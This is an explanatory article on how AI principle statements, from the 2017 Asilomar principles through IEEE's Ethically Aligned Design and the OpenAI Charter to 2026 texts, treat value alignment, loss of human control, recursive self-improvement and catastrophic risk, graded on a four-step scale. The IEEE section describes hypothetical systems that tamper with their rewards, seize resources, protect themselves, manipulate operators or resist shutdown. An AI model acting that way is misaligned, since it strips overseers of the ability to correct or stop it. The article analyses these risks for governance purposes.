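# Safety, control and catastrophic risk in AI principle statements, from Asilomar 2017 to the Bletchley Declaration and after

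## AI principle statements and the four risks traced here

An AI principle statement is a published, non-binding text about how people should develop or use artificial intelligence. The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, which came out of a conference in California, are an early and well-known example. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019. UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. Principle statements range in length from a page of one-line maxims to dozens of pages.

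The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* dates the "era of AI Principles" to roughly 2015 to 2020, when governments, the UN, the OECD and the EU felt the need to write down ethical principles and many philosophers helped them. Lawyers and technical specialists took over once the work turned to regulation. Governments have continued to issue non-binding texts, including declarations at a series of AI summits since 2023.

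Many kinds of organization issue AI principle statements. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) sorted 84 guidelines from around the world by type of issuer and found that private companies and government agencies had issued the most, in almost equal numbers, ahead of universities, intergovernmental bodies, non-profits and professional associations. A statement's force depends on who issues it and to whom. A company can order its own staff to comply, while an intergovernmental body can usually only make recommendations to its members, and a group of academics has no power over its readers.

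### Soft law

Lawyers call such texts soft law. Gutierrez and Marchant, in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, define it as a programme that "creates substantial expectations that are not directly enforceable by the government". Any organisation can write soft law and revise it without a parliament, and it applies across borders because it isn't tied to one jurisdiction. Its weakness is enforcement, since only about three in ten of the programmes in Gutierrez and Marchant's database publicly mention any means of implementing or enforcing them. Compliance with the rest depends on whether the people concerned have their own reasons to comply.

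Reputation is often the reason firms and states comply with soft law. In *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, Pasqua lists reputational incentives, public scrutiny and internal corporate governance as its supports, and warns that firms and states may ignore it when commercial or political pressure is strong. UNESCO goes a little further than most by requiring member states to report periodically on what they have done, but a state that does nothing faces no legal penalty.

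Philosophers' views of AI principle statements, as recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, range from "meaningless, toothless and politically harmful" to useful work in progress. One fairly good reason to take the wording seriously is that some of it later becomes law, so a risk that drafters leave out has at least one fewer route into binding rules. Pasqua traces the transparency and accountability requirements in the EU's binding AI Act to ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019.

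### Three meanings of "consensus"

Talk of a global consensus began when researchers compared many of these texts and found that privacy, fairness, transparency, accountability and safety kept recurring. Jobin and colleagues found convergence on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. They also found that no principle appeared in every document, and that documents using the same word differed over its meaning, its importance, whom it applied to and how to put it into practice. *Worldwide AI Ethics*, by Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, later examined 200 documents to see whether a global consensus existed, and identified at least 17 recurring principles.

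Most of these themes come from one side of a divide within the field. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes the divide as mostly one of emphasis: people in AI ethics concentrate on harms from present-day systems, such as bias, deepfakes and loss of privacy, while people in AI safety concentrate on what happens once AI can rival humanity for control. The word "safety" in a principle statement does not always refer to the second group's concerns. Jobin and colleagues filed it under non-maleficence together with security, harm, protection and precaution, so a guideline written to promote secure software could count towards the convergence even if its writers had never considered AI systems that people cannot switch off.

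"Consensus" itself can mean three different things, and the evidence for each is different.

Texts agree in wording when many of them have the same content, which a reader can check by comparing documents. This is the easiest kind of agreement to reach, since authors copy from one another and can all use a word as broad as "fairness" even when they disagree a good deal.

Agreement by signature exists when several parties endorse the same text. The list of signatories is firmer evidence of agreement, because each party had to decide whether to be on it. But a text that dozens of governments must all accept will tend to use phrases that none of them objects to, and a signature does not show how the signatory interprets those phrases.

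Agreement in action exists when the parties act on what they have endorsed, for example by passing a law, paying for testing, or holding back a product. The evidence for this lies outside the text and is easy to overrate. Pasqua cites an OECD database of more than 900 national AI policies and initiatives, in over 80 countries, as aligned with the OECD's principles. These are actions, but a government can align its policy with those principles by funding research or requiring transparency, and do nothing about the loss of human control.

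None of the three guarantees the others. Two governments might sign a declaration on catastrophic risk and then carry on as before, while two rival companies might test their models for the same dangerous ability without signing a joint statement.

### Value alignment

The four risks traced here are misaligned values, loss of human control, recursive self-improvement, and catastrophic or existential harm. "Risk" is a slightly loose word for the set, because value alignment is an aim that developers may fail to achieve, and recursive self-improvement is a process that could turn out well or badly.

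Value alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit human values. Some texts refer instead to "human intent", which is narrower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review for policymakers, covers both by defining alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human "intentions, values, or norms". In this definition, the humans may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Combining intentions and values may be convenient for technical purposes, but it hides the difference between them.

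*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes between possible targets for alignment. A system aligned with instructions does what a person literally tells it to do, which hardly any researcher wants. A robot told to get the dust out of the living room might throw away the carpet. A system aligned with intentions does what the person meant, and cleans the carpet. But if the person means to poison a neighbour, that system will help, while one aligned with widely shared human values will not. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) says more generally that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical. Intentions and values can overlap, since somebody may intend an AI system to "do what is best for everyone", and the system then needs some grasp of values to carry out the intention.

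Aligning AI with human values raises a political problem. Alignment research has mostly dealt with a single human operator, whose wishes a developer can at least try to discover. Aligning AI with the values of a whole society requires somebody to choose among those values, and *The Challenge of Value Alignment* concludes that people must agree collectively on suitable principles to prevent some from imposing their views on the rest. A clause about "human values" is therefore a broader commitment than one about "human intent", and it leaves more to be decided.

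"Human-centred" AI means that the people who build and use AI should put human welfare and rights first. The OECD's principles call for a "human-centric approach" that covers inclusive growth, human rights and democratic values, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. This differs from alignment because it is a demand on people and need not involve any view about the system's goals. A program that screens job applications and rejects older candidates because the employer wants it to is aligned with its user's intent, but nobody would call it human-centred.

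### Human oversight and loss of control

Human oversight is a person's ability to supervise, correct or stop a particular AI system in use. For example, a loan officer who can overrule a credit-scoring program has oversight of it. If the officer gets lazy and approves whatever the program suggests, oversight has failed and some borrowers may be harmed, but the bank can still turn the program off.

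Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose actions matter greatly. Specialists have not agreed on a single definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term for general-purpose systems operating outside anyone's control where regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), has a looser definition that does not require the loss to be lasting: "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The working definition here does not require that either, so a principle statement can count as mentioning loss of control without describing anything irreversible.

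Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, compared many such definitions and found further differences. Some authors have in mind a system more intelligent than any human, others only a sufficiently capable one. Some write "oversight" where others write "control", so readers have to look at what people would lose to tell which of the two a clause is about. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control, based on how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop. Deviation is harmful or inconvenient but fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the obvious case.

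Loss of control can mean a machine seizing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes a passive version, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control without any AI system gaining it, if AI causes enough disruption. The paper also objects, with some justification, that most writing on the subject never defines control.

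Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will detect dangerous behaviour in time.

### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems improving AI systems, so that each gain in ability helps to produce the next. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in 1965, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He was optimistic about it, provided that the machine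 was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Häggström argues that AI development may become orders of magnitude faster once AI systems match or exceed people at AI research, even if they do not surpass people at everything. A system might rewrite itself, but it might equally well design its successor. This acceleration is connected to the other risks mostly through timing, because if each generation of systems arrives faster than the last, people have less opportunity to notice that one of them is misaligned and to correct it.

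Self-replication means that an AI system makes working copies of itself, for instance on computers its developers do not control. The copies may be hard to shut down, but they need not be more capable than the original. This makes self-replication different from recursive self-improvement, although the two often appear in the same sentence. The EU's code of practice lists self-replication and self-improvement as separate sources of risk, and a clause that covers only copying does not count as a mention of recursive self-improvement.

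### Catastrophic and existential risk

Catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, whether from misuse or from the AI system itself. Existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Every existential risk is catastrophic, but a catastrophe need not be existential. If a terrorist group used AI to design a disease that killed several million people, humanity would survive, and the AI would have been under human control throughout.

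*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) observes that even an irreversible loss of control will not always lead to extinction or catastrophe; it could also lock in a dystopia or a world in which humans no longer matter much. Such an outcome, if permanent, would arguably still be existential, because humanity would survive but lose its prospects.

Three terms describe the systems people usually have in mind when they discuss these risks. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that equals people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Frontier AI means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. A frontier model of 2023 is no longer one in 2026, so a promise about "frontier AI" applies to different systems every year.

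### A four-step scale

Principle statements differ widely in length and style, so a simple scale makes them easier to compare. Each text gets a grade for each of the four risks, with catastrophic and existential risk counted as one. A "general safety clause" is one that calls for AI to be safe, robust or overseen without mentioning any of the four risks.

| Grade | What the text contains on the risk | Invented example, for loss of control |
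|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | None |
| 1 | Only a general safety clause | "AI should be robust and secure" |
| 2 | An explicit mention of the risk | "Advanced AI may escape human control" |
| 3 | A specific request made because of the risk | "Developers must test for loss of control before release" |

The clause about robust and secure AI scores 1 on all four risks because it is equally vague about each. Someone afraid of runaway machines might have written it, but so might someone worried about hackers in a hospital database.

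"Advanced AI may escape human control" is graded 2 on loss of control because it states the danger clearly but doesn't require anyone to act. On its own, the sentence is graded 0 on recursive self-improvement because it includes no mention of that process and no general request for safety. The clause on testing is graded 3 because it specifies who must do what, and by when. A text with several clauses on one risk receives the grade of its strongest clause.

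These grades rate only the wording. The testing clause would get the same 3 whether thirty governments had signed it or one person had posted it on a blog. The numbers show order, not amount, so adding them across risks would be meaningless.

The scale is a reading aid, and grading takes judgement. "Humans should remain in control of AI" might mean that a person, such as a loan officer, should oversee individual decisions, or that humanity should keep control of AI, and only the surrounding text can help tell which. A call for "great care" with self-improving systems could be graded 2 or 3, depending on how specific a request has to be to count. A 0 is also ambiguous, because the drafters may never have thought of the risk, or may have discussed it and dismissed it as science fiction.

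## The Asilomar AI Principles, 2017

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements on how people should research, build and govern artificial intelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks, published them in January 2017 after a conference in Pacific Grove, California. They include clauses on value alignment, recursive self-improvement and existential risk.

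### How the institute drew up the list

The organisers wanted to find out whether AI researchers had a shared vision for the technology. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), they first reviewed existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of opinions about how to manage it. They condensed the list into draft principles by looking for overlaps. Before the conference, they surveyed the attendees for corrections and additions and revised the draft heavily. At Asilomar, small breakout groups discussed the new draft, added some principles, improved others, and in several cases wrote rival versions of a single principle. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version. At least 90% of the attendees supported each of the 23 principles on the final list.

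This is decent evidence that few of the people present objected to any one principle. The group was also varied. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists about 160 attendees. They included Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned about superintelligence, but also Yann LeCun of Facebook, who considers such warnings overblown, and people from Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union.

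But a principle needed 90% support to get onto the list, so the figure doesn't show which subjects divided the attendees. A principle with 85% support would have been left out. The institute's account doesn't include the number of voters or the results for the versions that failed. The threshold also doesn't mean that 90% of attendees supported the whole list. If a tenth of them had rejected each principle, the average attendee would have rejected 2.3 of the 23, and every attendee could in theory have rejected at least one.

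Attendance was by invitation. The institute had just held a two-day workshop at the same place for researchers whose work it funded, and the sponsors included Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's founders. People who already took long-term AI risks seriously were probably overrepresented, so the vote can't substitute for a survey of AI researchers, let alone of the public.

Anybody could sign the principles after the conference. CSER (2017), a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk whose researchers had helped to develop them, reported over 1,500 signatures by the end of January. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) now lists 5,720. A California resolution of June 2023, reproduced in CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023), gives the same total (1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others), so the list had apparently stopped growing by then.

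The signatories include Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Stephen Hawking and Musk. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) also reports endorsements by research leaders at Google DeepMind, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI, though their signatures do not commit their companies.

### Ten principles, graded

The list has three headings: "Research Issues" (principles 1 to 5), "Ethics and Values" (6 to 18) and "Longer-term Issues" (19 to 23). Ten of the principles bear, or appear to bear, on the four risks.

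Under Principle 5, on race avoidance, development teams should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety standards. Under Principle 6, AI systems should be safe and secure throughout their working life, "verifiably so where applicable and feasible". Verification would be a serious demand, but the qualifier lets somebody, presumably the developer, decide when it applies. Both principles are general safety clauses and score 1 on every risk.

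Under principle 10, on value alignment, developers should design highly autonomous systems so that their goals and behaviour "can be assured to align with human values" for as long as they operate. This principle only just scores a 3. It covers a definite class of systems and requires assurance, so a company that released such a system without checking its goals at all would clearly be in breach. But it includes no method and no inspector, and it leaves open whose values count, which principle 2 lists as a topic for future research.

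Principle 16, "Human Control", is milder than its title suggests. It states that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems. A society that chose to delegate every decision would comply, even if people ended up unable to take those decisions back. The principle is a clause about oversight and gets a score of 1.

Under Principle 17, the power people gain from controlling highly advanced AI should improve, not subvert, the civic processes a healthy society depends on. The danger here is that a government or company could misuse an AI that obeys it. None of the four risks comes up, nor does safety in general, so the grade is 0.

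Principle 19, "Capability Caution", advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, because experts disagree about them. On its own, this advice about forecasting scores 0, but the principles after it depend on it, because a reader who was certain that AI would never rival people could ignore them.

Under principle 20, advanced AI could be "a profound change in the history of life on Earth" and deserves care and resources to match. The change might be wonderful or terrible. The principle is a general call for caution.

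Principle 21 says that catastrophic and existential risks "must be subject to planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact". It scores 2 because it names the risk. A 3 would require a request that somebody could clearly fail to meet, and anyone who does little about extinction risk can argue that the expected impact is small.

Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems designed to improve or replicate themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity. It distinguishes self-improvement, which raises quality, from self-replication, which raises quantity. It gets a 3 on recursive self-improvement, again narrowly, because the duty applies without anyone first having to estimate the size of the risk. The word "designed" is a weakness, because engineers might use an ordinary coding assistant to build its own successor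 without having designed it for that purpose.

Under Principle 23, people should develop superintelligence only in the service of "widely shared ethical ideals" and for the benefit of all humanity. The principle scores 0 under strict grading because superintelligence is a kind of system, not one of the four risks, and the condition concerns the developers' purposes.

| Principle | Value alignment | Loss of control | Recursive self-improvement | Catastrophic or existential risk |
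|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Race Avoidance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 Safety | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 Value Alignment | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 Human Control | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 17 Non-subversion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 19 Capability Caution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 Importance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 21 Risks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 22 Recursive Self-Improvement | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 23 Common Good | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole list (highest grade) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

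The score of 1 for loss of control is surprising given the list's reputation. The word "control" occurs several times, but no principle describes a situation in which people can't stop an AI system. A more lenient grader could give principle 22 a 2, because demanding strict control measures implies some fear of losing control.

The Asilomar AI Principles list value alignment under "Ethics and Values", near privacy and human dignity, which makes it look like a requirement for systems that people are already building. They list catastrophic risk, self-improvement and superintelligence under "Longer-term Issues". That heading amounts to a forecast, and the conference had not agreed on one. The workshop beforehand included a panel on whether recursive self-improvement would bring a fast takeoff, a slow one or none.

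Principles 20 and 21 are also conditional, since the effort they require depends on the size of the change or risk. This probably helped them pass the 90% threshold, because someone who expects a catastrophe and someone who thinks the idea is science fiction can both agree to a proportionate response, even if they would then act very differently.

### Disagreement among the signers

Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the list but objected to what parts of it seemed to imply. He told the Future of Life Institute that he agreed with principle 19, because scientists shouldn't make unjustified assumptions. But he thought the principle suggested that superhuman general AI was an immediate danger, and that this suggestion would distract people from nearer problems. He was much more worried about job losses, and about a terrorist programming an AI system to kill,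 than about a system deciding to kill on its own.

Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took the opposite view of the same principle. He argued that people working on AI safety should assume AI will become as capable as possible, just as cryptographers assume the worst case by default, because no harm is done if the assumption turns out to be wrong.

The analogy is imperfect because a longer encryption key takes little extra computation, whereas preparing for maximally capable AI takes money and researchers that could have gone elsewhere, which is Weld's complaint. Yampolskiy's argument works only if the preparations take few resources or the worst case is likely enough to justify them.

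Principle 21 produced the same split. Interviewed for Conn's *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (2017), Weld endorsed the principle but felt uneasy about its "implicit premise" that AI has a significant probability of posing an existential risk. He thought the immediate danger depended less on a system's intelligence than on its autonomy. He compared AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, which couldn't hurt anyone, with Knight Capital's far less intelligent trading program, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Yampolskiy argued that even a small probability of extinction is enormously important because of the number of people it would affect.

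The two sides were closer than this suggests. Bart Selman of Cornell, who was sure only that the risk was above zero, wanted some, but not all, researchers to take it seriously. Weld also applauded research on general AI. They disagreed mostly about how much attention the subject should get, which the principle does not specify.

Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who attended the conference, criticised the word "commensurate" because it could refer to the probability of a disaster, the damage, or the two multiplied together. Lin imagined a risk to everyone in the world with a probability of 0.000001%, and feared that the huge numbers would make the calculation unworkable. Among the roughly eight billion people alive, the expected toll is 80 deaths, which is bad but manageable. Including a hundred trillion people who might otherwise live in the future raises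 it to about a million. Two readers who accept the same probability could therefore disagree by a factor of more than ten thousand about how much effort the risk warrants.

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of highly capable AI, thought the principle too vague for a different reason. He argued that effort should depend on how much good it would do, and that a smaller risk sometimes deserves more effort because people can make more progress on it. He proposed saying instead that machines that match or exceed people at learning and planning pose "enormous global accident risks" if mishandled, and that researchers should maintain enough trust among themselves that nobody feels pressured to rush. His version makes a definite claim about the danger, and it might well have had trouble reaching 90% agreement.

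Principle 10 drew milder disagreement. Francesca Rossi of IBM told the Future of Life Institute that she would extend it beyond autonomous systems to those that only advise a human decision-maker. Anca Dragan of Berkeley explained its purpose without appealing to the idea of robots rebelling. She said machines will optimise whatever people tell them to, so people should specify the world they actually want.

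### Criticism and replies

Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher, refused to sign the principles. He explained in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017) that the list calls for transparency only about the causes of harm and about judicial decisions. He wanted developers to disclose the purpose and means of every advanced AI system, because the public would otherwise have to trust "technology elites" to interpret ambiguous principles fairly. For instance, principle 10 includes no way of balancing people's conflicting values. Hibbard had been a guest at the institute's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico but was not invited to Asilomar, where he would have argued for a principle requiring this disclosure.

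Garbowski (2017), in *A Critical Analysis of the Asilomar AI Principles*, also objected to the vagueness of the list, which leaves undefined terms like "beneficial" and "common good" that philosophers have argued over for centuries. He considered the list a good starting point, but insufficient without clearer definitions and strict regulation. FIfF, a German association of computer professionals, welcomed the attention to the subject but complained that the conference's motto, "Beneficial AI", had set the tone of the principles in advance.

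Some critics thought the list too weak on the dangers it was best known for addressing. *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues, 2018) examined it for the Federation of German Scientists (VDW). According to the summary in *The VDW Statement on the Asilomar Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the federation regards the principles as a useful basis for discussion but thinks they do too little to limit uncontrollable progress in AI, and it wants more weight on precaution.

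The institute never presented the list as a finished code. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the organisers hoped that the principles would provide "material for vigorous discussion and also aspirational goals". They followed up with articles and interviews on individual principles, several of which contain the objections above. Toby Walsh, a signer, called the list "a work in progress". Lin gave another reason for the loose wording when he told a reporter, as quoted in Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*, that the group was setting standards for a field with "no cohesive identity". These are fair answers to the charge of vagueness, but the discussion has not led to any change in the text of the 23 principles.

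They also do not address objections to how the institute chose the participants. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, compare the conference with its namesake of 1975, when about 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar to agree on safety rules for genetic engineering. Publicly funded scientists led that meeting, and they discussed laboratory hazards they understood well. Blue and Hogan argue that the 2017 meeting gave wealthy people and technology companies a chance to define the problem. They accuse the institute of promoting longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority, and of drawing attention away from present harms such as racism, surveillance and the concentration of corporate power.

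Parts of this are overstated. Blue and Hogan put attendance at over 1,000, several times the number of people Conn names, and they list the industry critic Meredith Whittaker as absent, although the caption of the group photograph names her. Only five of the 23 principles concern the longer term, while others cover privacy, liberty and shared prosperity. Still, the words "bias" and "discrimination" do not appear in the list, a striking gap for 2017, and the public had no part in drafting it. Nobody consulted a broader group, so it is unknown whether one would have kept principles 21 and 22.

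### The California resolutions

Thilo Hagendorff included the Asilomar principles in his comparison of AI ethics guidelines, and the institute quoted principle 20 in its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training. California gave the principles their most official endorsement.

California Assembly member Kevin Kiley introduced Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215 on 5 April 2018. In the resolution, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), the California Legislature "expresses its support" for the principles as guiding values for AI development and public policy. According to Open States' *ACR 215* (2018), the Assembly adopted it on 25 June and the Senate on 30 August, by 39 votes to none, and the Secretary of State filed it on 7 September. A concurrent resolution expresses the legislature's opinion and creates no legal duties for AI developers, although the institute announced that the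 State of California had adopted "legislation". The resolution's only instruction is for the Assembly's chief clerk to send copies to its author.

A second Assembly member, Josh Hoover, introduced a nearly identical resolution, ACR 96, on 12 June 2023. The Assembly adopted it by 74 votes to none on 14 August. The Senate referred it to its Judiciary Committee on 23 August and took no further action. CalMatters gives its status as "Failed". AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws, wrongly lists it as enacted on 30 November 2024. The two-year legislative session ended that day, which may explain the mistake.

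The Assembly passed ACR 96 unanimously, but it did so on its consent calendar, a procedure for uncontroversial business, and no organisation had registered support or opposition. The staff analysis suggests that not everyone read the principles closely. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), written weeks after the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, says the resolution "does not speak specifically to the existential threat" in that statement. Yet one page earlier it reproduces principle 21, which refers to existential risks. It also credits the principles with promoting AI that benefits the environment, though none of them mentions the environment. California's endorsement is therefore very weak evidence that its legislators were worried about existential risk.

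### The 2026 principles on nuclear and biological security

In April 2026 more than 100 experts met at Asilomar for a conference on AI in the nuclear and biological domains. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog et al., 2026), published that June, sets out seven principles. Despite its name, it is not a revision of the 2017 list. The conference secretariat adopted it based on the experts' discussions, without the kind of vote held in 2017, so it reflects the organisers' conclusions and only indirectly the participants' views.

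The 2026 principles cover much less ground than the 2017 list, but in much more detail. The 2017 list includes a principle against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons but does not mention nuclear or biological weapons. Under the 2026 principles, AI systems must not initiate, authorise or cause the use of nuclear weapons, and human decision-makers must be able to override AI outputs even under severe time pressure. Militaries should deploy new surveillance and nuclear command systems only after these have been shown to reduce the risk of nuclear use. The principles also call for developers of frontier AI to assess new capabilities before release, and for their legal and financial obligations to reflect "the overriding priority of preventing extinction risks".

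The 2026 text gets a 3 on catastrophic and existential risk. It also gets a 3 on loss of control, within the nuclear domain, since an AI system that could launch missiles without anyone being able to overrule it would fit the definition. It gets only a 1 on value alignment and recursive self-improvement, for its general demands for oversight. The extinction risks Berke and colleagues describe come from weapons that existed long before AI, and they worry that AI will make those weapons easier to acquire or more likely to be used. A government could accept all seven principles without believing that an AI system might ever turn against people by itself.

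## Statements by experts, companies and professional bodies, 2017–2019

The Asilomar list included clauses on value alignment, self-improvement and extinction. Most of the experts, companies and professional bodies that published principles over the next two years ignored them. A few wrote something specific about at least one of the four risks, but the most detailed of these texts remained a draft.

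### IEEE's chapter on superintelligence

An IEEE programme published a draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) for public comment on 13 December 2016, a few weeks before the Asilomar conference. The IEEE is the world's largest technical professional organisation and had over 400,000 members at the time. More than a hundred people contributed to the draft, and one of its eight chapters dealt with the safety of AGI and superintelligence.

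The two texts contain nearly the same sentence about developing superintelligence for all humanity and in the service of "widely shared ethical ideals". The IEEE draft credits it to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The two groups also had people in common. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute chaired the committee responsible for the chapter. The resemblance is therefore poor evidence that engineers and AI researchers had reached the same view independently.

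The committee worried mainly that a badly specified goal becomes more dangerous as a system becomes more capable. Such a system might tamper with the source of its own rewards, or acquire resources and protect itself because both are useful for almost any goal. The committee recommended that research teams make their systems "corrigible", meaning that operators can shut them down and modify them, and the systems help or at least don't resist. It also wanted teams to test potentially unsafe systems in secure environments and prepare them for an unexpected, rapid gain in capability.

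The committee argued that teams should do all this early, and compared AI with the programming language C. To save memory, the designers of C marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length, which has left programs open to a common type of attack ever since. The analogy shows that an early design choice can be hard to reverse. It doesn't show that a mistake in AI would lead to anything worse than the decades programmers have spent patching C programs one at a time. The case for greater harm depends on the committee's further claim that small defects in a sufficiently capable system could have a very large impact.

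The committee did not want developers to rely on restraints. In its view, a system is not "safe by design" if it has strong incentives to manipulate its operators and only a restriction on its actions stops it. The committee wanted monitors and tripwires to be a second line of defence.

The most practical recommendation was for review boards of impartial experts. Each organisation would decide in advance which events trigger a special review, such as a system performing far better than expected, improving itself rapidly or failing to be corrigible. An outsider could check whether a company had such a board and list, but could not check compliance with most of the Asilomar principles so easily.

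The committee wanted systems that their operators can modify and shut down, but it also wanted designs that would bring about good outcomes regardless of the research team's morals. It did not explain how to achieve both, given that a system that accepts every modification from its operators will also accept immoral ones.

The draft scores 3 on value alignment, loss of control and recursive self-improvement. It scores 2 on catastrophic and existential risk because the chapter describes very large impacts but includes no request specifically aimed at preventing a catastrophe. The chapter never uses the word "catastrophe".

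The second draft followed a year later and kept the chapter, but in more hedged language. IEEE's *Executive Summary* of that draft calls the subject "Alleged" AGI and says that, "according to some theories", systems become dangerous and hard to correct. It still warns that people probably cannot align every AGI-level design with human interests. It lists the topic under "Future Technology Concerns", alongside autonomous weapons, mixed reality and affective computing (machines that detect or imitate emotions).

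IEEE published the first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* in 2019 without three committees' chapters, which covered AGI and superintelligence, autonomous weapons, and extended reality (previously called mixed reality). In the acknowledgements, IEEE explains that it left them out "for timing reasons" and that they might appear later, once they had completed their review and IEEE had accepted them. Of the four future concerns in the second draft, the book included only affective computing.

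The explanation may well be true. But IEEE had also planned for its committees to vote on every recommendation before the final version, and votes tend to take longest on the most divisive subjects. An outsider could not easily have told a shortage of time from a lack of agreement.

The eight general principles of the first edition include human rights, well-being, transparency and competence. One is that creators should guard against "all potential misuses and risks", which is a very general safety clause. Value alignment remains in a more modest form. Designers should identify the norms of the community in which a system will work and build those norms into it, which makes sense for a robot in a care home even if superintelligence is never built. The principles and executive summary score 3 on value alignment and 1 on the other risks.

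IEEE does not appear to have published the missing chapter since. It now runs a successor programme, the Global Initiative 2.0, whose plans include standards for generative AI, toolkits for industry and government, and a community of "AI Safety Champions". The programme's description mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence.

### The OpenAI Charter

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was still a non-profit laboratory. The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and described OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI committed to doing the research required to make AGI safe and to encouraging other developers to adopt the results. It also expected safety and security concerns to lead it to publish less of its other research.

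The Charter is best known for OpenAI's promise to stop competing with and start assisting any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race, with no time for adequate safety precautions. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

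Keeping this promise could have left OpenAI with no reason to exist as a separate laboratory, whereas Asilomar's principle on race avoidance only calls for teams to cooperate. However, the conditions left OpenAI plenty of room to decline. The Charter names no outside judge of whether a rival was value-aligned or how close it was to AGI, and two sensible people might easily put the same project's chances at 30% and 60%.

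The promise in OpenAI's Charter also did not apply to a reckless rival, although a race against one would be the most dangerous kind. This exclusion makes some sense, since helping a reckless project finish sooner wouldn't make anybody safer, but it means the clause could only have ended a race between careful developers. The Charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that safety advocacy alone would not be enough, and a company with that policy is likely to be in a race already.

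The Charter's grades are lower than one might expect. It gets only a 1 on value alignment because it uses "value-aligned" to describe the rival project and the people in it, not the AI system's goals. It also gets a 1 on loss of control and recursive self-improvement. Its pledge to avoid enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity" earns a slightly generous 2 on catastrophic and existential risk. The promise to stop competing doesn't raise any of these grades because it responds to haste in general. This is a weakness of the scale, which gives no credit for a demanding safety promise unless it names a particular danger.

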